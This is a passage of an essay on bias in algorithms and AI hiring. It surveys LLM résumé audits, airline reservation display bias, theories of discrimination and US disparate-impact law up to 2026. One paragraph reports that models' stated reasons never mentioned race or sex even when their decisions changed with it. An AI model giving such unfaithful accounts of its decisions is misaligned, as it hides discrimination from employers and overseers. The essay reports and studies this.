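Hiring audits come closer to measuring real harm than word tests, which only show associations. Researchers give a model two applications that differ only in the name, as economists have long done with human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real American job adverts. Each model had to decide, yes or no, whether to offer a phone interview.

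GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, picked only the candidate with a distinctively White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. A large experiment with human recruiters at big American companies had found 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine of them favoured Black ones. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

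| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The largest gaps in the new direction were 3.0 points in favour of Black candidates, from a small Llama model, and 5.8 points in favour of women, from Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, treated everyone about equally. Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the study is better evidence about later models than about the earlier generation as a whole.

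Makers and employers often tell a model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on real résumés with the names changed. With a bare prompt, the instructions almost eliminated the gaps between groups. But when the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and the gap in one open model rose from 2 to 11 points. The models also favoured women over men, though usually by less.

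The gap remained when the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's page, which had been one possible explanation. It disappeared when they asked the models to give reasons before deciding, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The stated reasons never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude's decision had changed with the candidate's race or sex, so an employer who read the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

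Models favour different groups in different tasks. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women of six ethnic groups. Every model gave higher estimates to the male versions on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of this gap came from descriptions that the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women, which an employer might pay differently regardless of gender. When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

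The wording of the job advert can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six open models gave women lower scores when an advert used assertive language, and gave non-White candidates much lower scores when the wording implied they weren't welcome. The effect came mainly from stating the candidate's group outright, so a model does not always correct itself when the group is obvious.

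Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for caste bias in India. They put surnames from protected castes and tribes, and other surnames, on résumés for 14 jobs and found no significant difference in scores. DeepSeek did give one résumé for a surgeon's job 30 points under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Since other differences went the opposite way, this looks more like Friedman and Nissenbaum's random glitch than like bias, though it could harm the candidate either way. The order of the résumés had a much clearer effect. When asked to pick the better of two candidates, all four models chose the stronger one significantly more often if that résumé came second.

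### Overriding a correlation or hiding it

Makers' later training probably changes models' decisions as well as what they say openly, so Hofmann's finding that it merely covers up prejudice doesn't hold everywhere. GPT-5.4 mini did not prefer White names even when it answered with a bare yes or no, where a prejudice that training had only covered up should still have appeared. A change in what models say openly also can't explain a preference for Black candidates that never appears in the stated reasons.

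However, the information about race stays in the model. Karvonen and Marks ran open models on texts about Black and White people and compared the average internal activity to find a direction that tracks race. They then shifted the activity for every new résumé to the midpoint along that direction. If texts about one group averaged 2 and those about the other averaged 6, every résumé would be set to 4. This cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under one, where written instructions had failed. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

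Post-training may leave the learned association in place and add an opposite bias, which would fit these results. Suppose learned associations take two points off a Black candidate's score and post-training adds two. The candidate gets a fair score in cases like those used in training. In an unfamiliar task, either effect may be stronger, so the gap can go either way, as it does between phone interviews and salaries. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to post-training, but they did not audit base models. Running the same pairs of résumés through a base model and its finished version, as Bladon and Bent did with countries, would show how much of the gap came from post-training.

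## Whether intention makes a moral difference

Bladon and Bent could not tell whether Alibaba made its model favour China deliberately or by accident. Users get the same answers either way, but most people would judge the company more harshly if it had acted on purpose.

Dividing harms into "intended" and "unintended" misses many distinctions. Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, Stinson distinguishes recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, from negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. There are also designers who want the harm, who accept it without wanting it, or who could not have known about it.

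| What the designers want or know | Case |
| --- | --- |
| *Aimed at:* they want the disadvantage, for itself or as a means | American Airlines lists rivals' flights lower to win their passengers |
| *Foreseen and accepted:* they know it will happen and have another goal | Franglen keeps the penalty for foreign names so that his program matches the St George's panel |
| *Reckless:* they know of a serious risk and carry on | DUO notices "a certain bias" in its inspectors' reports and keeps its student-grant profile |
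| *Negligent:* they should have seen the risk but didn't | Two researchers train a program to recognise criminals by their faces |
| *Blameless:* they had no reason to suspect it | Engineers build a chest X-ray model before anyone knows that X-rays can reveal race |

The face study, by Wu and Zhang, used identity photographs of convicts and of people presumed innocent. Stinson notes that the program recognised nearly all the convicts but labelled more than half of the others as convicts too. She calls the study negligent because the researchers could easily have found out why Francis Galton's similar 19th-century work was discredited, and how unevenly police and courts decide whom to suspect and convict.

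### Sabre and Apollo

American Airlines began working with IBM on computerised reservations in 1951 and launched its system, Sabre, in 1960. In the mid-1970s American and its competitor United, whose system was called Apollo, started putting terminals in travel agencies. Both systems also listed other airlines' flights, since no airline flew everywhere and few agents had more than one system. According to *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agencies with 43% of the industry's revenue used Sabre and agencies with 27% used Apollo. Such systems sold 57% of all airline tickets by value.

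An agent typed in a route and a time, and the program ranked the flights. The usual criteria put nonstop flights above flights with a stop, direct flights above connections, and flights near the requested time above others, according to *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (Rezendes, 1988), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

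The owners then added rules that favoured themselves. In the court's hypothetical example, a customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. Apollo adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight, ranking it as if it left at 12:30, and lists United's first. The screen still showed the true departure times, so an alert agent would not be fooled. But it had room for only eight flights, and such penalties could push a more convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent might never open.

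*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how American Airlines staff learned that travel agents tended to pick the first flight listed, even when it wasn't the best one. The staff called their work on the rankings "screen science". One technique was to choose criteria that matched distinctive features of American's flights, such as the airports where its passengers changed planes. Such criteria didn't have to mention any airline. Over time, agents noticed that the first flight was often an American one that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives.

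American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display, and the market share it brought, was the "competitive raison d'etre" for creating Sabre. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) reports that American and United defended their profits as a fair return on innovation. Rezendes was unconvinced because only those two airlines had route networks large enough to make such a system worthwhile, and a government regulator had awarded them the routes.

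Crandall's testimony leaves little doubt that American meant to take bookings from its rivals. It presumably didn't want to put passengers on slower flights, but it must have known that its ranking would do so. American therefore intended one harm and merely accepted the other. The case also shows that deliberate bias doesn't require prejudice, since American wanted other airlines' customers and need not have disliked the airlines.

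### What the ban on display bias changed

In 1982, the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Justice Department began to investigate at Congress's request. The board banned biased displays from November 1984, except those biased against certain foreign airlines. It also required each system's operator to disclose the ranking criteria, their weights and the programmers' specifications to anyone who asked. United challenged the rules in court and lost.

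The ban left much of the owners' advantage in place. Rezendes told Congress that, by the owners' own analyses, having a reservation system raised their airline revenues by 9 to 24% before the rule and by 9 to 15% afterwards. The Transportation Department attributed the remaining gain to a "halo effect" from the close business relationship between an agency and the airline that supplied its system. GAO later identified another possible cause. A system shared hardware and software with its owner's internal reservations, which could make the owner's flights easier and more reliable to book. Rivals could lose bookings this way even if nobody intended it.

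Complaints about displays continued, and a notice in the Federal Register (1997) discusses a change to Apollo that was said to help its main owners, United and US Airways, at the expense of Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let the ban lapse that July, because American carriers had sold their stakes in the systems and airlines were selling more tickets online. The present rule, *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a company to favour an airline in its system's results if it discloses this at the top of each page. The company must disclose any factor "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity", so it can't avoid the duty just by leaving airlines' names out of the formula.

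### A head tracker built in 1998

Crandall knew what his system did, but MacCormick (2023) was surprised to discover what his own did, as he describes in *I accidentally created a racist A.I. algorithm in 1998*. As a doctoral student, he was building a program to follow a person's head on video and decided to use skin colour as a clue. He photographed his own face and hands and those of two or three other people who happened to be in the building. He then picked out the skin-coloured pixels and fitted a statistical model to them, and the tracker worked well.

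MacCormick's supervisor asked him to demonstrate the program to some visiting Japanese executives. As they walked in, MacCormick realised that everyone he had photographed was white. The program worked reasonably well on the visitors, but it could easily have failed on other people.

MacCormick calls what he did thoughtless, and it seems negligent, because his program relied on skin colour. The fault was a small one in a quick test of a prototype, and he reports no harm to anyone. But after the demonstration, he knew about it. A designer who makes the same discovery and then releases the system unchanged is reckless. MacCormick published his results and does not say whether he added other skin colours first.

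He also suggests that designers may drift towards narrow data without noticing, because narrow tasks are easier. Someone with a fixed time to practise will get better at recognising elms than at telling apart five kinds of tree. Likewise, a tracker built only for white skin will be more accurate on white skin than one that has to handle every skin colour.

The finished skin model was a table of 12 numbers, and MacCormick points out that nobody could tell from the numbers that the model was biased. The numbers would have been the same if a racist had picked the same photographs on purpose.

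### Masking

Masking is deliberate discrimination hidden behind a neutral-looking algorithm or feature. Barocas, in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, takes an example from Alistair Croll. A company collects information about the music people like. They assume it will use the information to suggest songs, but it uses it to guess their race and refuse them loans. Barocas comments that the prejudice belongs to the company and that data mining is only its tool.

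In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst warn that anything that can bias a program by accident can also be used to bias it on purpose. A prejudiced employer can collect unrepresentative records, insist that biased past decisions are good examples for the program to learn from, or use features too crude to pick out the good candidates in one group.

The small lender's records show how the last of these could work. Suppose a manager wants to keep out an ethnic group whose members often move house, and the lender accepts scores of 70 or more. Under the full rule, movers who have paid every bill score 76 and get loans. The manager then drops bill records, saying they cost too much. The program now scores applicants only on whether they have moved. Of the 50 past borrowers who hadn't moved, 38 repaid, so every applicant who hasn't moved scores 76. Of the 50 who had moved, 28 repaid,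 so every mover scores 56 and is rejected.

A lender that had never thought of buying bill records would arrive at exactly the same rule, so no one can tell what the manager intended from the code or the weights. The accounts might give a clue. Each rule approves 50 of the 100 past borrowers, but 43 of those approved under the full rule repay, compared with 38 under the crude one. A lender needs a reason to give up good business, though saving the cost of the records might be one.

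Sometimes an algorithm's rules reveal what its designer intended. A 30-minute penalty on a competitor's flights has no obvious innocent explanation, while a preference for certain connecting airports might have one. Sandvig and colleagues describe tests that Benjamin Edelman ran in 2010, which found what looked like handwritten rules putting Google's own services at the top of some search results. Google Health, for example, always came first in his searches on health. Google had said it would never use such rules, and it stopped after some publicity. A model with learned weights contains no handwritten rule of this kind that could reveal intent.

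The better evidence is usually outside the program. Memos and testimony can show what people wanted, as Crandall's did, and warnings can show what they knew, as at St George's and DUO. How people respond to a discovery is also evidence. Amazon edited its recruiting models and eventually abandoned them, which makes a plan to exclude women seem unlikely. It would also help to know which alternatives the designers tried. If the manager had tested the rule with bill records, seen that more movers got loans, and only then dropped it, the excuse about cost would look weak.

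A company's conduct is not conclusive evidence of its intent. It may correct a fault only because a journalist has asked about it, and a company that fears lawsuits may avoid keeping records or testing for disparities. Barocas and Selbst think accidental bias is the more pressing problem, since prejudiced employers can already hide their motives without the expense of building a program. Their argument was stronger in 2016, when building one took more skill.

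### Three theories of wrongful discrimination

If nobody can establish what an algorithm's designers intended, it matters a great deal whether the wrongness of its bias depends on their intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether it does because they disagree about why discrimination is wrong.

Suppose the lender uses its original rule, which requires a score of 80, and nobody there knows that most recent movers come from one ethnic group. A woman from that group has paid every bill, but she moved last year, so she scores 76 and doesn't get a loan.

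Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that the basic wrong in discrimination is disrespect. People deserve to be recognized both as having interests that count equally and as individuals who make their own choices. Someone can fail to recognize others in this way without hating them, simply by not caring what happens to them. On this view, the refusal may not be wrong in itself, because the lender considered how the woman had paid her bills and didn't know that the rule mainly disadvantaged one group. It would be wrong if the lender never checked because it didn't care who lost out. Two lenders with identical programs could therefore differ morally, which many people will find plausible. But the theory is hard to apply to a large company, where it may be unclear whose attitude counts.

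In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman asks whether the treatment demeans people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth, from a position of power to put them down. What an act expresses depends on history and social context, not on the person's intention. Separating pupils by race is demeaning even if the seats are equally good, while separating them by the first letter of their surnames normally isn't. A penalty for moving house probably doesn't demean the woman, since moving has no such history. A penalty for living in a Black neighbourhood might, because of the history of redlining, even if a program found the correlation by itself. Critics object that people disagree about what acts express. It is also odd to ask what a weight expresses when no applicant will ever see it.

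Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it leaves people worse off, and that harm counts for more when it falls on people who are already badly off. On this view, the lender's ignorance does not affect whether the refusal was wrong, though it may affect how much blame the lender deserves. The theory fits the way many researchers study algorithms, by measuring who loses and how much. However, every lender refuses somebody, so the theory needs a baseline for judging whether the woman is worse off. She is worse off than she would be if the bar were 67, but lowering the bar also leads to more defaults, which other borrowers may have to pay for. The theory also does not easily explain what is wrong with bigotry that does no harm. If a racist lender turns someone down and she gets a better loan elsewhere, most people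 would still say that the lender wronged her.

The theories agree on more than this case suggests. They disagree most about the period before anyone knew who was losing out. Once the lender learns this, its reasons for keeping the rule start to matter on Eidelson's view, and the harm continues on Lippert-Rasmussen's.

### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman has since proposed another reason to object to accurate and well-meant rules. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), she argues that people have a reason not to make an earlier wrong worse by using its effects as grounds to disadvantage the victims further. One of her examples is an insurer that charges battered women more. The insurer may be right that they are more likely to file claims, and it had no part in the violence, but charging them more adds to the harm they have already suffered.

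Whether this applies to the lender depends on why people moved. If landlords had illegally evicted tenants from one ethnic group, the 20-point penalty would lead to those tenants being refused loans because of the evictions. If people had moved for better jobs, there would be no earlier wrong to compound. The data include only the moves, so a designer has to find out why people moved some other way.

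Hellman treats this as a reason that others can outweigh, not as a ban. A ban would be impractical because past injustice has affected income, education, health and arrest records, and a lender that ignored all such information would have little left to use. Eidelson objected in a 2021 article that the focus on past wrongs is misplaced. He is more concerned that accurate predictions preserve a pattern of inequality between groups, which can be bad whether or not each disadvantage began with a wrong.

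### Many hands

These arguments are mostly about one person making one decision. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum describes how responsibility gets lost when many people contribute to a system, which she calls the problem of "many hands". Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included software faults, poor testing, a confusing display, exaggerated claims of safety and weak follow-up of accident reports. No single person caused all of these problems, and most of them would have done little harm alone.

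The Dutch student-grant profile also involved many people, from the staff who picked its features to those who chose whom to visit. Each could have been slightly careless without intending or even foreseeing the sixfold disparity in visits. Students were wrongly accused, but someone looking for a guilty individual might find nobody.

Nissenbaum thinks people should still answer for harm nobody intended. She says people too readily blame the computer or accept software faults as unavoidable, and she wants clear standards of care for judging everyone involved. MacCormick similarly holds everyone in the room responsible for preventing bias. Sharing responsibility can be fair, but it can also leave each person waiting for someone else to act, so an organisation may do better to name one person who must check the results.

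### How people judge algorithms and humans

Psychologists have tested whether people react differently when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies, several of them based on Amazon's recruiting tool. In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening gave women lower ratings. Half read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and half that a self-learning algorithm did. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with various statements.

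| Average rating | Human | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral outrage at the discrimination | 73.4 | 61.1 |
| Prejudice behind it | 74.7 | 59.4 |
| Intention not to hire women | 74.8 | 54.1 |

The gap in outrage is 0.42 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The first 240 participants had not shown a significant difference, so the researchers publicly registered a plan to enlarge the sample, then did so. Five further studies, covering race, age and sex, also found less outrage at algorithms, with effects from 0.26 in a broadly representative British sample to 0.80 in the smallest study.

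When Bigman and colleagues adjusted for how much prejudice people saw, the difference in outrage disappeared. This suggests that people get angry at a motive and see less of one in a machine. Participants were still fairly angry at the algorithm, though, and attributed a good deal of prejudice to it. They were more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had built it, so people do consider a program's makers when they know who they are.

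*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) similarly found that when an AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, people blamed its developer and user more but did not blame the system itself more. People can therefore feel less anger at a program and still blame the people behind it.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster that shares a researcher with the earlier work, reports the opposite result. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought algorithms were more motivated by sexism than humans who did the same thing. The short abstract doesn't explain the conflict. People may also spot bias more easily in a program than in themselves. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), participants saw more of their own biases in decisions attributed to an algorithm than in decisions attributed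 to themselves, and were more likely to correct them.

People also object to discriminatory algorithms when nobody has mentioned a motive. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 people about programs trained on past human decisions to advise on hiring or bail. Participants of every political leaning condemned programs that favoured historically privileged groups, but they split over programs that favoured marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as programs that treated everyone alike, while conservatives rated them as badly as those favouring the privileged. Much of the disagreement came from different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants that the system was unjust did not change their views.

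Ordinary people's reactions to discrimination affect what companies can get away with, even though they can't settle which theory of discrimination is right. In another of Bigman and colleagues' studies, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated than when an employee did. If real juries and customers react the same way, a company that wants to discriminate has another reason to use an algorithm to do it.

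## Whether the law asks about intent or effect

A rejected job applicant can usually bring two kinds of claim against an employer. In a direct discrimination claim, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, she argues that the employer treated her worse because of a protected characteristic. In an indirect discrimination claim, or disparate impact, she argues that a neutral-looking rule puts her group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. American plaintiffs generally must prove intent for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact. Since April 2025, the Trump administration has been trying to get rid of disparate-impact liability.

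The postcode program illustrates the tests. It learned from prejudiced managers' decisions, using only postcodes, and accepted 90% of group A but 20% of group B, although the groups were equally qualified. Suppose these are ethnic groups, and a woman from group B who lives in the postcode sues the employer under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against job discrimination.

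### Disparate treatment

To show intentional discrimination, a rejected applicant has to prove that the employer turned her down because of her ethnicity. Few employers admit to that, so since *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) courts have let plaintiffs build a case from the circumstances. She first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and kept looking. The employer then has to give a legitimate reason. It will answer that its program predicted a low chance of hiring for everyone in her postcode, including the 80 applicants from group A who live there. To win, she has to prove that this reason is a cover for discrimination, which it probably isn't if the employer never checked who lives in the postcode.

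Showing that the employer knew of the harm might not be enough to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a state's preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means adopting a rule "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, an employer who foresees the harm and accepts it to save time has not intended it.

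But intent doesn't require ill will. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any future children. The Court held this was disparate treatment because the policy openly sorted people by sex. So if the postcode program had used ethnicity as a feature, the applicant would have a strong claim even if nobody disliked group B. Deleting that feature changes the results only from 100% and 0% to 90% and 20%, but it makes her claim of disparate treatment very hard to prove.

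She could try to rely on the managers' prejudice. *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about hostility to a military reservist, held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor sets out to get someone fired and an unbiased superior acts on the supervisor's reports. A program trained on biased decisions is a little like the unbiased superior, but the supervisor in *Staub* was targeting a particular person, while these managers made their decisions about other people before she applied. With learned models generally, the prejudice may belong to people who had no part in the decision, while the people who adopted the program can truthfully say they had no view about the applicant's group.

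### Disparate impact

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. Lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no significant relationship to job performance. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sets out the test's three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) and then argues for a narrower version.

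The applicant first has to identify a particular practice and prove that it causes a disparity. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other agencies adopted guidelines that include the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of a disparity. Here the ratio is 20% ÷ 90%, or 22%. Chance can't explain the gap, since a program that accepted the same number of people regardless of group would have accepted about 152 of the 200 applicants from B, not 40. If the program were more complicated, she might be unable to say which part causes the disparity. Title VII lets her treat the whole process as one practice if she can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

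The employer then has to prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". This employer would struggle to prove this, because its program predicts whom the managers would have hired, not who would do the job well. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill tried to validate its tests by comparing workers' scores with supervisors' rankings of them. The Supreme Court was unconvinced, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. An employer can't justify a program just by showing that it accurately reproduces unreliable labels.

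Suppose instead that the program predicted who would stay for a year, and the postcode mattered because people there have a long journey to work. The employer's defence might succeed, and the applicant would then have to prove that another practice would serve the employer equally well with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. She could propose a different test, or an equally accurate model that produces less disparity. Such models often exist, but the data needed to find one usually belong to the employer or its supplier. She loses if the alternative is clearly worse at predicting who will stay. An employer that didn't know about the alternative can also argue that it never refused to adopt it.

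Intent also affects what a plaintiff can win. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, she can recover punitive damages and damages for distress only if the discrimination was intentional. In a disparate-impact case, a court can order the employer to pay lost wages and stop the practice.

### When a correction counts as unequal treatment

An employer who discovers the gap can't close it by giving group B a lower cut-off. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex.

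Discarding a test's results can be unlawful too. New Haven, Connecticut, used an examination to choose firefighters for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw the results out because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had earned promotion, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a claim.

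Designers have more freedom to change a test before anyone has taken it. In *Ricci* the Court said that employers may consider in advance how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. On that reasoning, an employer can compare several models and choose the one with the smallest racial gap, since no applicant has yet earned a place that the choice would take away. The Office of Legal Counsel disagrees, arguing that even race-neutral steps are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance.

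The best correction in the postcode example used group membership in training and then scored everyone as if they belonged to the same group. This treats every applicant the same way, but the designer has still used ethnicity to set the weights. Neither *Ricci* nor the ban on adjusting scores clearly covers this approach. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers who attempt race-conscious corrections can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied in good faith on guidelines from 1979, which allowed some race- and sex-conscious measures after an analysis found an adverse impact.

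### The quota argument

On 23 April 2025, three months before the order on "woke AI", President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The main reason, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), is that such liability forces organisations to rebalance outcomes along racial lines.

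There is a serious argument that liability based on effect pushes employers towards quotas. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. Proving that a requirement is necessary costs money and may fail, while an employer that hires from each group at similar rates is unlikely to face a claim. Suppose an employer has 450 jobs to fill. If it hires 375 people from group A and 75 from group B, the selection rates are 46.9% and 37.5%, which exactly meets the four-fifths rule. The employer could adjust its choices until it has hired 75 people from B, without checking whether its program measures anything useful. Anyone from A who loses a place this way has lost it because of ethnicity. The Supreme Court warned in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) that if plaintiffs could win on raw numbers alone, many employers' only practical option would be quotas. The Office of Legal Counsel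 adds that the government may not pressure employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practise.

Title VII already limits this pressure. It doesn't require employers to give anyone preference because of an imbalance, and an employer who proves that a test is necessary for the job can normally keep it, unless there is an equally good alternative. But proving this costs money, so some pressure remains. It is hard to know how many employers respond with quotas, because quotas are illegal and employers who use them have reason to hide it.

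### Bias that leaves no evidence of intent

The best argument against the order is that most algorithmic bias leaves no evidence of intent, often because nobody intended it. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows thinks the right test for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. An applicant can pursue that question without knowing what anyone intended. DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, checked its profile only for direct discrimination and so missed a twofold disparity. An American agency that looks only for intent could miss similar disparities.

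Algorithms also make quotas less necessary. An employer can test a program on thousands of old applications before using it, compare it with other models, and often reduce a gap between groups without preferring anyone. This is much harder with a panel of managers. The quota argument is strongest when a disparity reflects a real difference in qualifications and no other method predicts as well, but that is also when the employer's defence should succeed. For hiring algorithms, then, the case against the order seems stronger, provided courts accept good evidence of job-relatedness and employers can afford to produce it.

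### What federal agencies changed

The order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, notes that it also pushed them to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions already won. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations for recipients of federal money. The EEOC has stopped disparate-impact investigations, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, its only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that more employers were using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

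On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII unconstitutional. The Office would keep disparate-impact claims only to expose likely intentional discrimination, and would make each step of such a claim harder for the plaintiff.

| Step | Test in Title VII | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The plaintiff proves that a particular practice causes the disparity | The plaintiff must show from the start that the practice caused it, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices |
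| Justification | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts presume that job requirements are job-related |
| Alternative | The plaintiff proves that the employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact | The plaintiff needs specific evidence that such a practice is available |

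Under this reading, the employer with the postcode program could blame the gap on segregated housing and call the program a convenient way to sort applications. The applicant could reply that a postcode has no plausible connection with the job. Her case might survive, because the managers were prejudiced and the disparity could help expose their prejudice. But if accurate data about an unequal society caused the harm, there would be no prejudice to expose, and the person harmed would have little hope of winning.

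The EEOC has since withdrawn much of what employers used to check themselves. In October it voted to rescind 2012 guidance on rejecting applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). On 8 December it voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule (TrustList, *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*). SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) confirms that this was a final rule.

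The same day, the commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026) describes the commissioners' July debate over the proposal. The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports encourage employers to make decisions by race and sex, and cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Kotagal replied that there was no evidence that reporting causes discrimination, and that the data reveal patterns that individual complaints may miss. Algorithms make her point about patterns more important, because an applicant normally sees only her own rejection.

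### Private plaintiffs and Workday

Neither an executive order nor a Justice Department opinion can repeal Title VII. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, as the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that employers will use the department's arguments in court, so judges may still narrow the disparate-impact standard. For now, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers that the opinion is no "free pass" to stop monitoring their hiring tests.

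In *Mobley v. Workday*, an important private case about hiring algorithms, Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and had received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, although it doesn't hire the applicants itself.

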